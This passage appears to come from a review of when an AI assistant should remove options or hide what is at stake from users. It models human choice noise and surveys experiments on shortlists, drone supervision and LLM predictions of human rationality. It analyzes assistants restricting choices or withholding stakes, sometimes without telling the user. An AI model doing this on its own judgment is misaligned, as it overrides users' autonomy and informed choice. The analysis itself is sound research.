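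This works only if the assistant already knows what the options are worth. If it is inferring their value from the user's choices, repetition misleads it. In the earlier example, the second and third matching choices raised the assistant's confidence from 65% to 86%, but only because the user's errors were independent. If she is repeating her first choice, the later ones add no information and the assistant's confidence should stay at 65%.

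Persistent errors also give the assistant a different reason to prefer the summary. Suppose the user settles on a fixed response to each message a page could contain. The manual has four possible messages, each appearing a quarter of the time, while the summary has two, each appearing half the time. A policy's expected reward weights each case by its frequency, so her chance of settling on the right response is 1 / (1 + exp(−β × frequency × gap)). At β = 2, she gets 3.709 with the manual and 3.928 with the summary. In this example the summary is better for her at every β above 0, even for the very noisy users who do better with the manual under the ordinary formula. The manual does worse partly because it divides her experience into more cases, which adding an irrelevant detail would also do.

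*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) suggests modeling a person as a mixture of habitual behavior and Boltzmann choice. If a user acts from habit half the time and ignores the page when she does, the summary's advantage at β = 1 falls from 0.066 to 0.033. Removing the worse flag would still protect her if she habitually chose it.

*AssistanceZero* relies more on data. In a house-building game set in Minecraft, human models that only pursued the reward predicted people's actions poorly and built faster than people did. Models that imitated recorded players predicted actions well but built too slowly, while models that combined imitation with planning predicted fairly well and built at close to human speed. An assistant's incentive to filter under such a model depends on the recordings. If few of them show people using shortened menus or summaries, the model has little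 basis for predicting how people would respond to them.

### Ten copies of the same option

The Boltzmann formula also overstates how many mistakes people make on long menus that contain near-copies. At β = 1, a user who chooses between one option worth 2 and one worth 1 has an expected utility of 1.731. If ten identical options, each worth 1, replace the second option, the formula gives her only a 21% chance of picking the best option, and her expected utility falls to 1.214. But someone who can see that the ten are identical still faces the same two-way choice and has no reason to make more mistakes.

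Suppose a menu has one option worth 2 and ten copies of an option worth 1. An assistant that trusts the formula would predict a gain of 0.517 from removing nine of the copies, when the actual gain may be zero. The formula also has the odd implication that the assistant could help by repeating the better option instead of hiding anything. Listing the option worth 2 ten times beside a single option worth 1 raises the user's predicted expected utility from 1.731 to 1.965.

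Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct for this by dividing each option's weight by its total similarity to everything on the menu, including itself:

P(a) ∝ exp(β·U(a)) / Σ s(a, b)

The sum is over every option b, and s(a, b) can be scaled so that it is 1 for identical options and close to 0 for very different ones. With ten identical options, each one's weight is divided by 10, so together they count as one option and the user's expected utility returns to 1.731. If each pair of the ten has a similarity of 0.5 instead, each weight is divided by 5.5, so together they count as about 1.8 options and her expected utility is 1.599.

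The correction was designed for robots that predict how people will move, where every path has countless near-copies. In an online study, one group of participants chose between equally long paths to the left and right of an obstacle, and 47.5% went left. Another group saw two more paths on the right, similar to the original right-hand path. The Boltzmann formula predicted that 23% of this group would go left, the corrected model predicted 47.5%, and the actual figure was 41%. This differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the corrected one. However, the second group had only 37 people, so near-copies may still have a modest effect.

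The correction works only if the assistant measures similarity as the user does. A booking assistant may treat two flights with the same price and times as identical, even though the user avoids one of the airlines. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) addresses the same problem for systems that learn a reward function from people's comparisons of AI answers. It requires that adding a copy of an existing answer leave the learned reward unchanged.

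### One person, many error rates

*Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) argues more broadly that models of how people give feedback to AI systems should be personal, contextual and dynamic, because people differ in expertise and personality, the setting affects how careful they are, and they learn and get tired. The paper lists 18 research questions rather than proposing a new formula, and acknowledges that researchers use simple models because more realistic ones make learning harder.

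*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a person would have to know the exact value of every option to follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, which is a strange requirement for a model of limited rationality. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) keeps the formula but lets β vary between comparisons, so that a system learns less from judgments that a cognitive bias has probably distorted.

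A varying β matters for filtering because the assistant's choice of page might change it. If exact numbers made the user with the two flags more careful and raised her β from 1 to about 1.8, the manual would be as good as the summary. The case for the summary therefore assumes that people aren't more careful when they see exact numbers.

In all these models, removing options improves the expected outcome whenever people sometimes choose worse ones and the assistant knows which is best. Withholding the stakes can improve it only if the error rate depends on the absolute size of the gap in value between options and falls quickly enough as that gap grows. Other reasons for showing less, such as the length of a page, would apply equally to details unrelated to the stakes.

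| How people err | Remove options? | Withhold stakes? |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann choice | Yes | Yes, if β × gap is above about 2.4 |
| Random lapses at a fixed rate | Yes | No |
| Boltzmann relative to the range of option values | Yes | Not with two options; sometimes if another option fixes the range |
| Normal noise | Yes | Yes, if the gap is above about 1.4 standard deviations of the noise |
| Cauchy noise | Yes | No |
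| Difficulty with trade-offs | Yes, but removing only one can backfire | No, though hiding the trade-offs can help |
| Misreading long documents | Yes | Only if it makes the page easier to read |
| Persistent errors | Yes, and only the options she wrongly picks | Yes in the flag example, partly because she has fewer cases to handle |
| Boltzmann corrected for similarity | Yes, with little gain from removing near-copies | As for Boltzmann choice, with two distinct options |

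## What experiments with people show

Several large studies have given people fewer options and counted their mistakes. Experiments on withholding information have mostly left out distracting details rather than what is at stake in the decision.

### Shortlists for labeling images

In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) had 2,751 people make 194,407 predictions about 1,200 distorted photographs. Each photograph showed one of 16 things, such as a dog, a clock or a truck. People working alone chose the right label 76.0% of the time, and an image classifier did so 84.8% of the time.

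The assistant shortened the list of labels by keeping only those that the classifier scored above a cut-off. Raising the cut-off shortens the list but makes it more likely to leave out the right label. The researchers used 120 images with known labels to work out how often each cut-off would leave out the right label, a technique called conformal prediction.

When the shortlist contained the right label, people were more accurate with shorter lists, except on the easiest images, which they almost always got right. The result supports removing wrong options, but it doesn't show that people judge the remaining ones more carefully, because the Boltzmann formula predicts the same pattern even with a fixed β.

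The study compared a strict version, in which people had to choose from the shortlist, with a lenient one that added an "Other" option leading to the remaining labels. People were more accurate with the strict version at every competitive cut-off, even though they were bound to be wrong whenever the shortlist lacked the right label.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the shortlist contains the right label for 95% of images, and people who may choose labels outside it find the right one in half of the remaining cases. This option adds 2.5 percentage points to their overall accuracy. If it also lowers their accuracy by more than about 2.6 points on the images where the shortlist contains the right label, they do worse overall.

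In the lenient version, people found the right label outside the shortlist less often than they chose a wrong label when the right one was on it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez use this to explain why the strict version did better. But their count of wrong answers includes people who picked another label from the shortlist, which the strict version also allows, so it doesn't measure how much harm the "Other" option did.

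### How well the formula predicted people's choices

An earlier method for choosing the cut-off relied on the Boltzmann formula. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, began with a record of how often people confused each pair of labels when choosing from the full list. If C(b) is the share of people who answer b when the right label is a, the estimated accuracy with a shortlist that contains a is

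P(correct) = C(a) / Σ C(b)

where the sum runs over every label b on the shortlist. This is the Boltzmann formula with log C(b) in place of β·U(b). The paper tested the method only in simulations that used the same kind of formula to predict people's choices. They suggested that people would make about 80% fewer mistakes with the shortlists than alone.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's method finds a cut-off without the formula, by trying different ones on real people and gradually dropping those that do badly. To learn faster, it assumes that someone who finds the right label on one shortlist would also find it on a shorter one that still contains it. The cut-offs it found gave people significantly higher accuracy than the cut-off chosen with the formula, although the paper plots the difference without stating its size. Even after the researchers scrambled the data for every image to break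 the assumption about shorter shortlists, one version of the method found a cut-off that was only 3.8% less accurate than the best.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) compared the formula's predictions with the answers people gave in this study. As the cut-off changed, predicted and actual accuracy followed the same trend, but the formula tended to overestimate people's accuracy. An assistant that relied on it would therefore tend to overestimate the benefit of removing options. In a separate simulation with equally distorted images, the formula predicted that shortlists would raise accuracy from 77% to 92%.

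But the Boltzmann formula may not be the only cause, because this method also averages people's errors over easy and hard images. Suppose everyone recognizes the dog in half of the dog photographs, while in the other half, 40% of people answer "dog", 40% "cat" and 20% something else. On average, 70% answer "dog" and 20% "cat", so the method predicts that people choosing between those two labels will be right 70/90, or 78%, of the time. However, the classifier will mostly offer both labels for the hard photographs, and for those alone the formula predicts only 50%. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues also tried a version that takes difficulty into account.

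People choosing from shorter lists tended to do worse than the formula predicted. The researchers had fitted the formula to choices from all 16 labels, so if shorter lists made people much more careful, they should have done better than predicted. This is some evidence against the idea that β rises when an assistant shortens the list, though the averaging could have hidden a modest rise.

### Which labels to remove, and who loses

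De Toni and colleagues also looked for the shortlists that would help a simulated person most, assuming the formula was correct. Their algorithm produced longer lists overall than conformal prediction, but it was two to three times less likely to put the right label beside the one people most often confuse with it. Similarly, removing the middle option can help a Boltzmann-rational user more than removing the worst, because the user is more likely to choose the middle option by mistake.

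The new shortlists helped only slightly more than the best conventional ones. For the most distorted photographs, the simulated person was right 60.3% of the time alone, 86.0% with the best conventional shortlists and 87.4% with the new ones. Because the simulated person followed the formula exactly, real people might gain even less.

An average gain can also hide losses. If people get 76 of 100 images right alone and 86 right with an assistant, the assistant may have corrected 10 answers, or it may have corrected 15 and made 5 right answers wrong. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) estimates how often a shortlist of labels makes someone wrong who would have been right alone. Every cut-off that removed labels caused some of these errors. When they were limited to one per 100 predictions, the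 assistant couldn't use the most accurate cut-offs.

An assistant that maximizes expected utility would accept those losses if the gains were larger, but a hospital might not, especially if the losses kept falling on the same kinds of patients. The estimate depends on an assumption that no experiment can check, because nobody can observe the same person answering the same question both with and without help.

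### Fighting a simulated wildfire

Labeling a photograph takes a single decision, but *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested a series of decisions in a game about a forest fire. In the study, 1,600 people played the game 16,000 times. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles. On each turn the player puts out one burning tile, and then the fire spreads at random to neighboring tiles.

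An AI trained on 150,000 games scores each burning tile by the expected benefit of putting it out. The assistant rescales the scores so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0. The player may choose any tile whose score is within ε of the best. A small random boost occasionally makes an extra tile available. At ε = 0 the player has almost no choice, and at ε = 1 every burning tile is available.

Players did best when ε was between 0.08 and 0.12, close to the end of the range where players have no choice. Their average reward was 29.65% higher than that of unaided players and 2.31% higher than that of the AI playing alone. The reward is minus the number of tiles that catch fire, with later losses slightly discounted. So for every 100 tiles that unaided players lost, the AI alone lost about 72, and players with the best shortlists lost about 70.

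Most of the improvement therefore came from the AI, and leaving people some choice added a little more. The 2.31% figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best range of ε after seeing the results. But several other values of ε also did better than the AI alone.

The player's contribution must come from correcting errors in the AI's scores, since both see the same board and the player has no private information. With a small ε, the player chooses among tiles with similar scores, where the AI's ranking is least reliable and a wrong choice probably does little harm. When one tile scores far above the rest, the assistant leaves only that one. This fits the rule that an assistant should remove an option only when its judgment is more reliable than the user's.

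Before the main study, the researchers tested the assistant on simulated players matched to the results of 30 volunteers. The candidate player models included several with Boltzmann-type noise. The simulations correctly suggested that the best ε would be between 0 and 0.3. A rough model of human error was enough to choose which settings to test, but the researchers still needed real players to find the best one.

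### When only one action is left

In *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), 274 people supervised a delivery drone in ten short videos. Each video ended in an emergency, such as strong wind or a low battery, and the participant had seven seconds to choose an action. The screen always showed six actions, but depending on the participant's group, all six, four, two or only one were available, and the rest were grayed out. In the first nine videos, exactly one action would save the drone, and the simulated AI always left it available.

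Participants with one selectable action were more accurate than those in every other group, as expected, since they had no wrong action to select. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six actions. Removing up to four wrong actions may not have helped because the researchers kept the wrong actions that people had chosen most often in an earlier study.

The Boltzmann formula predicts only a small gain from this kind of removal. Suppose with all six actions, 50% of people choose the right one, 35% choose the most tempting wrong one, and 15% choose one of the other four. Removing those four raises accuracy to 59% (50/85), while removing only the tempting one raises it to 77% (50/65).

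The study also found some evidence of a small gain from having fewer actions. In its regression, participants with six actions were about 15 percentage points less accurate than those with two in the first round and about 20 points less accurate in the fifth. By the ninth round, the difference had almost disappeared.

Having only one action made participants feel less autonomous and see the task as less meaningful. The table gives the regression's estimates on a scale from 1 to 7:

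| Selectable actions | Autonomy, round 1 | Autonomy, round 9 | Meaningfulness, round 1 | Meaningfulness, round 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.31 | 4.17 | 4.96 | 4.72 |
| Two | 4.62 | 4.81 | 5.08 | 5.18 |
| Four | 4.54 | 4.82 | 4.96 | 5.27 |
| Six | 4.76 | 5.05 | 5.27 | 5.43 |

The groups' ratings differed little at first, but then fell for participants with one action and rose for everyone else. After the tenth round, in which every action led to a crash, the one-action group's autonomy rating fell further to 3.85 and its meaningfulness rating to 4.53. The number of actions didn't affect how much participants enjoyed the task. But participants worked with the system for only about ten minutes, and the researchers expect that motivation might suffer over a longer period.

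In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) report that participants offered only one action also felt less responsible for the final crash, while those offered two felt about as responsible as those offered six. Offering a second action was therefore enough to preserve people's sense of control and responsibility, but it also removed most of the accuracy gain. Both papers warn that designers could exploit this by offering choices that make no real difference.

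A benevolent assistant that considers only the drone's safety would leave the supervisor one action. If it also considers how the supervisor feels about the work, it may be better to offer more actions. The formal models of filtering omit these feelings because the human's reward in them depends on what happens, not on whether she had a say in it.

### Tasks with a right answer

In all three tasks, everyone wants the same result and the researchers can check who achieved it, so the noise in people's choices is mostly error. The results don't apply to choosing films or flights, where the noise may reflect people's tastes.

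The AI was also better than people at each task. In the drone study's regression, participants with two actions were right between about 50% and 70% of the time, depending on the round. Leaving them only one action would therefore still have helped if the AI had been right 80% of the time, but would usually have made them worse off if it had been right 50% of the time.

The participants were online workers with no special training. Expert users might gain less from restriction, or mind it more. The researchers also told participants about the restrictions or showed the unavailable actions in gray, so none of the studies tested an assistant that removes options without telling the user.

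Some evidence from medicine suggests that shortlists can also help professionals. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez cite a study in which a Google tool that suggests possible skin conditions improved the diagnoses of doctors and nurses in one of every eight to ten cases. The doctors and nurses could still make other diagnoses, so the tool resembles the lenient version of the image study more than the strict one.

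### Long menus when tastes differ

Consumer researchers have studied long menus that have no single right answer. In a well-known experiment by Iyengar and Lepper (2000), shoppers could taste either 6 or 24 jams. About 30% of those who stopped at the small display later bought a jar, compared with 3% of those who stopped at the large one. The idea that long menus discourage people from choosing became known as choice overload.

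Later experiments often failed to find choice overload. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 50 experiments with about 5,000 participants and found an average effect close to zero. The results varied widely, with some experiments finding that more options hurt and others that they helped. The average therefore doesn't support having an assistant always shorten menus.

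Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *Choice Overload*, tried to explain the variation with data from about 7,200 participants. They found that long menus do more harm when the options are hard to compare, when the decision is difficult (for example, because time is short), or when people don't know what they like. It also matters whether people are trying to choose something or only browsing. Under these conditions, a shorter menu may help even when its options are no better on average.

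These studies mostly measure whether people buy anything, how satisfied they are and whether they regret or change their choice. None of these measures shows directly how often people pick a worse option. Someone who walks away from 24 jams may be avoiding the effort of comparing them, as in Fudenberg and Strzalecki's model, where choosing from a long menu is itself a burden. So the overload experiments are better evidence of that burden than of how β changes with the length of a menu.

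### Simpler pages

In *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers*, Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues (2007) tested whether simpler information helped people choose between hospitals. Participants understood more and made better choices when they saw only the most important information, or when the presentation made it easier to tell good results from bad. People who were less comfortable with numbers benefited most.

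The hospital study supports Emmons and colleagues' informal story about the long manual more than it supports their formula. The simpler pages still showed how the hospitals differed in quality, and they helped because people could find and understand what mattered. The formula predicts that hiding the stakes will help reliable choosers and harm very noisy ones. If people who struggle with numbers are also noisier choosers, the study found the opposite pattern.

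But the study doesn't refute the formula's prediction, because the researchers didn't hide the stakes. A page can leave out visiting hours and still show how much safer one hospital is than another. An assistant should therefore remove irrelevant details first.

### Whether people err less when more is at stake

Hiding the stakes helps only if people make fewer mistakes when they think more is at stake. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* with 1,236 college students in Nairobi. The students worked on reasoning problems that people often get wrong, and some could earn more than a month's income for a correct answer. Very high stakes made them spend about 40% more time on the problems but improved their answers only slightly or not at all.

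Making a small decision look important would make people work harder but do little to prevent mistakes of this kind. The flag example differs because the user already knows the right answer and only has to act on it. High stakes might prevent careless slips even if they don't improve reasoning.

Other experiments suggest that people judge value relative to a range, as in the model that divides each gap by the range in view. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri, 2021), 800 people learned by trial and error which of two symbols gave more points. In some pairs, one symbol gave 10 points 75% of the time and the other gave 10 points 25% of the time, a gap of 5 points on average. In other pairs, the probabilities were the same but the reward was 1 point, so the average gap was 0.5.

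Under the Boltzmann formula with a fixed β, someone who picks the better symbol 75% of the time when the gap in average value is 0.5 should pick it more than 99.99% of the time when the gap is 5. But participants learned to pick the better symbol about equally well in both kinds of pair. When the researchers then mixed the pairs, many participants preferred a symbol worth 0.75 on average to one worth 2.5, apparently because the first had been the better of its pair and the second the worse.

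If people adjust to each pair of options in this way, an assistant gains nothing by hiding the stakes. But they may adjust to what they have seen over a longer period. In *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice*, Frydman and Jin (2022) found that people respond more precisely to payoff sizes they have seen often. A user who regularly sees gaps of both 1 and 7 might then judge both on the same scale and make more mistakes at 1, which would again give the assistant an incentive to hide the stakes.

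No published experiment appears to have directly tested the prediction about hiding stakes. Researchers could do so by telling all participants which of two options is better, telling only half of them by how much, and comparing the two groups' error rates. With the flag example's numbers and β = 1, the formula predicts error rates of 13.5% with the manual and 1.8% with the summary. About 80 independent decisions with each page would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Detecting the difference in average losses would take about 1,100.

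The closest evidence suggests that people might rarely make the predicted mistakes. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, asked people to choose between two imaginary lotteries, one worth 20 cents more on average. When the description made it obvious that this lottery was at least as good in every case, all 88 respondents chose it. When a different description of the same lotteries hid this, 58% of another group chose the worse one.

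The Boltzmann formula predicts the same error rate for both groups because the gap in value is the same, and that rate is always below 50%. If people almost never choose an option they can plainly see is worse, the user with the two flags would get about 4 with either page, so her assistant would have no reason to prefer the summary.

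## When the assistant misjudges how noisy a person is

An assistant can't observe a person's β, so it has to estimate or assume a value. A wrong value can make it filter too much or too little.

### What a wrong β costs

In the earlier example, the two options differ by 3 and the assistant is 80% sure which is better, so it should remove the other option only if the user's β is below about 0.46. If her β is 1 but the assistant believes it is 0.3, it removes an option and she gets 2.40 on average instead of 2.86, a loss of 0.46. If her β is 0.3 but the assistant believes it is 1, it leaves both options and she gets 2.13 instead of 2.40, a loss of 0.27.

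Each loss is the gap between the options times the difference between the user's accuracy and the assistant's. The reliable user picks correctly 95% of the time, 15 points more often than the assistant. The noisy user picks correctly 71% of the time, 9 points less often. Treating the reliable user as noisy costs more here only because 80% is closer to 71% than to 95%. The order changes if the assistant is surer of itself:

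| How sure the assistant is | Loss from treating β = 1 as 0.3 | Loss from treating β = 0.3 as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| 95% | 0.01 | 0.72 |

The two losses are equal when the assistant is about 83% sure. A misjudgment causes no loss if it doesn't change whether the assistant removes an option. For example, an assistant that is 80% sure leaves both options whether or not it mistakes a β of 1 for a β of 5.

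If an assistant is unsure about β and simply uses its average estimate, it will overestimate how well the user chooses, because her accuracy rises with β at a slowing rate. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that β is 0.3 and a 30% chance that β is 1. The average, 0.51, is above the threshold for leaving both options. But the user's average chance of choosing correctly is only 78%, so the assistant should remove one.

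With the two flags, she loses more when the assistant overestimates her reliability than when it underestimates it. If her β is 0.26 and the assistant believes it is 1.3, it opens the summary and she loses 0.339. If the two values are swapped, it opens the manual and she loses 0.086.

### What choices reveal about β

The Boltzmann formula depends only on β × gap, so someone who picks the better of two options 71% of the time could have a β of 0.3 and a gap of 3, or a β of 1 and a gap of 0.9.

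Within one task, the assistant doesn't need to determine which is right, because the best menu and the best page also depend only on β × gap.

The assistant can misjudge how noisy a person is when it reuses β from a task that measures value on a different scale. Suppose it watches a commuter choose between routes that differ by 3 minutes. She takes the faster one 71% of the time, so her β is 0.3 per minute. The assistant then helps her choose between two phone plans that differ by $3 a month, and it is 80% sure which is cheaper for her. Using β = 0.3 per dollar, it predicts that she would pick the cheaper plan only 71% of the time, so it hides the plan it thinks is more expensive. But if a dollar matters as much to her as four minutes, and she is equally noisy in both tasks after converting minutes to dollars, her β is 1.2 per dollar. She would have picked the cheaper plan 97% of the time,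 so hiding one costs her about $0.52 a month on average.

A common scale may not be enough, because some choices are harder than others. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out that demonstrating a task to a robot can be much harder than saying which of two attempts was better, so they recommend a separate β for each kind of feedback. To measure it, they give people a known goal, so that the differences in value between the options are known too, and find the β that makes the people's behavior most likely. In their experiments, four such goals with five responses each were enough for a useful estimate. The method assumes that people pursue an assigned goal as carefully as their own.

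If the assistant doesn't know a person's goal, it can't infer even the sign of β from her choices. A β of 1 and a gap of 3 predict the same choices as a β of −1 and a gap of −3, but the second pair describes someone who reliably picks what she likes less. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve this problem, so an assistant needs some prior assumption about how people err.

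The same paper says an assistant overrides a person's preferences when it puts her in a situation where her behavior leads to high regret, judged by the preferences the assistant attributes to her. Under this definition, leaving her alone can also count as overriding her. For the assistant that is 80% sure, the regret from removing an option is 0.46 if β is 1, and the regret from leaving both options available is 0.27 if β is 0.3. Which action overrides her more therefore depends on β, which can't be determined from her choices alone.

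Some noise helps an assistant learn what a person wants. A perfect chooser always takes the better option, so her choices show which option she prefers but not by how much. A noisy chooser errs more often when the options are close in value, so her error rate reveals the gap between them in units of 1/β. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports a similar benefit from shortsightedness, which can make people with different goals behave more differently. The benefit depends on the assistant modeling the error correctly.

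### Learning from past choices and predicting the next one

An assistant may use β twice, first to infer what someone wants from her past behavior and then to predict how well she will choose. If it overestimates β in the first step, it becomes too sure of her preferences and removes too many options. The same error in the second step makes it expect too few mistakes, so it removes too few options.

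The two effects can cancel. Suppose either A or B is better by 3, with equal probability, and the assistant's only evidence is her past choices between them. If she has picked A n(A) times and B n(B) times, the log-odds that A is better are (n(A) − n(B)) × 3β. The assistant should remove B when the log-odds exceed 3β, which happens when she has picked A at least two more times than B. This rule doesn't depend on β, so misjudging β does no harm here.

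The effects don't cancel if the assistant learned her preferences in another way. Suppose it watched her demonstrate a task once, with a true β of 0.3, but assumed a β of 1. If the gap in utility between two options is 3, it is 95% sure which one she prefers, when it should be 71% sure. She then chooses from a menu with a β of 0.6, which the assistant estimates correctly. She would pick the better option 86% of the time, but the assistant removes the one it thinks is worse. This leaves her with the better option only 71% of the time, so her utility is 0.44 lower on average.

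Ghosal and colleagues found the same danger in the first step, when the robot infers a person's goals. In their simulations, overestimating β made these inferences much worse, while underestimating it did less harm. When someone makes a mistake, a robot that assumes a high β treats it as strong evidence against her true goal. When she makes no mistakes, her true goal remains among the best explanations of her behavior whatever β the robot assumes. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a lower β when in doubt.

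That advice is about learning. An assistant that also used the low estimate to predict choices would remove options from people who didn't need the help. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes another way to read too much into behavior. A robot can assume that a person deliberately chose one kind of feedback over another. Regret was high when the robot assumed this but the person hadn't thought about the choice.

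### Filtering removes the evidence

When only one option is left, the Boltzmann formula gives it a probability of 1 for every β and every utility, so by Bayes' rule, seeing the user choose it does not change the assistant's beliefs about β or the user's preferences.

This makes one of the two mistakes last longer. If the assistant mistakes a reliable user for a noisy one, it removes an option and then sees no choices that could correct its mistake, so she loses 46 over 100 decisions. If it mistakes a noisy user for a reliable one, it leaves both options and can observe her errors, provided it later finds out which option was better. After ten choices, the evidence would typically favor β = 0.3 over β = 1 by more than 20 to 1, and she would have lost only about 2.7. Because removing an option also removes this data, the longer-lasting mistake can outweigh the one-off comparison even when the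 assistant is 90% sure of its judgment.

An assistant can often learn how noisy a person is with little expected loss. The assistant that gives a 70% probability to β = 0.3 and 30% to β = 1 should remove an option if there is only one decision. If it instead leaves both options for ten decisions, its total expected loss is about 0.50. It can then keep both options only if she chose correctly at least nine times. That rule gains about 0.095 per decision over always removing one, so the gains exceed the loss from the trial within six further decisions.

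The assistant can still learn from other evidence. If it sees how things turn out, it can learn that it is right 60% of the time instead of 80%, which lowers the threshold for removing an option from 0.46 to 0.14, but it still won't know how the user would have chosen. Milder filtering preserves more evidence. A user with three options left still reveals how she compares those three, and a user with the summary still shows how often she types the wrong flag. But an assistant that always opens the summary never finds out whether she makes more mistakes when she knows that little is at stake, which is the assumption that justified the summary.

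### The human models behind a Minecraft assistant

*AssistanceZero* shows how much the choice of human model can matter to an assistant in practice. It compared eight models of a person building a house in Minecraft. Two pursued only the reward. One used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with added randomness to approximate Boltzmann rationality, and the other used the planning method AlphaZero. Three models imitated recorded players, and three piKL models combined imitation with planning. For the imitation and piKL models, the table shows the versions trained on all the recordings. Lower prediction error is better.

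| Human model | Error in predicting people who built alone | House completed after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% |

The prediction error is a cross-entropy, the average negative log of the probability a model gave to each move a person made. An error of 1.98 means the model typically gave the person's move a probability of about 1 in 7, and an error of 12.23 means about 1 in 200,000. The game has a little over 20,000 possible moves, so the PPO model predicted people worse than a uniform guess would.

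The researchers then trained an assistant with each human model and tested it with all eight. The assistants trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst, and those trained with piKL models did best, measured by how much of the house got built and how little the simulated person had to do. The comparison somewhat favors piKL, because six of the eight simulated people had learned from the same 18 recordings of five players.

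The assistant trained with the piKL model in the table also helped real people. Sixteen participants needed significantly fewer actions to build a house with it than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The study didn't test the assistants trained on the reward-only models with real people, so we don't know how badly those would have done.

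One setting in the piKL model controls how strongly it pursues the reward, much as β does. *AssistanceZero* reports that the model completed only 36% of the house in five minutes with the value that best predicted people's moves, and 60% with a value that made it pursue the reward more strongly. The researchers chose a value in between because no single value matched both people's moves and their speed.

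These assistants place and break blocks, so the experiment doesn't directly test filtering. But chat assistants have a similar problem. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained one assistant with a language model playing a user, and another with a simulator trained on real users' messages. They asked 283 people to compare the results. The first assistant beat its untrained version only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance, while the second beat it 58% of the time. In automated tests, a larger role-playing model didn't help.

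Suh and colleagues attribute the gap to simulated users being too predictable. Real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that simulated customers also volunteer more information. One might give a full name, an email address and an order number in the first message, where a real customer just mentions a return. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

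### How rational language models expect people to be

An assistant built on a language model already has some implicit expectations about people. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested five models (Llama 3 8B and 70B, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) on predicting people's choices between two gambles, such as a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $10. It compared the predictions with the choices of at least 15 people on each of 9,831 problems.

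When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff. People's actual choices correlated only 0.48 with that rule and 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. The other models' predictions also followed the rule more closely than people's choices did, with correlations from 0.57 for the smallest Llama to 0.93 for GPT-4 Turbo. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices, its answers were less rational and closer to what people did.

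Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were noisier and didn't closely match either the rule or people's choices. Reasoning made the models better at predicting which problems drew people towards which gamble, but it also made their answers all-or-nothing. For three of the four models tested both ways, reasoning increased the average squared error in the predicted share of people choosing a gamble. A β that is too high would have the same effect.

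These correlations aren't estimates of β. Someone who takes a guaranteed $5 over a 50% chance of $12 may dislike risk, but that choice is irrational under a rule that compares average payoffs. People also depart from the rule in systematic ways, which no value of β would capture.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) later tested newer models on different tasks, using economic games and personality surveys. Claude Opus 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced between 53% and 70% of the standard deviation in people's answers. Centaur-70B, a model trained on psychology experiments, reproduced 93% but ranked 18th of 20 at predicting individuals. A narrow spread could result from underestimating either the noise in people's choices or the variety in their tastes, and only the first is a mistake about β.

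The closest evidence on noise comes from *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026), which gave language models the choices from a field experiment on jobs, including whether to work from home. The share of people who took an offer changed smoothly with its terms. The language models' curves looked more like steps, because a model that rated one option higher kept choosing it. The Boltzmann formula produces a step when β is infinite. But the models were making their own choices, and a model could still predict that people choose more noisily than it does.

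*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also finds that models' own choices fit expected-utility theory better when the models reason first. Making good choices and predicting people's choices are separate skills. In one four-option task in *S1CogBench* (2026), the open model that made the best choices predicted people's choices less accurately than random guessing would have.

Language models aren't always too rational. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports a test in which older models forecast demand from past sales. A perfect forecaster would give the latest change a weight of 0 when demand is stable and 0.94 when it is unstable. People used weights of 0.59 and 0.89, while GPT-4 used 0.16 and 0.33. GPT-4 was therefore closer to the ideal than people were when demand was stable, but much further from it when demand was unstable.

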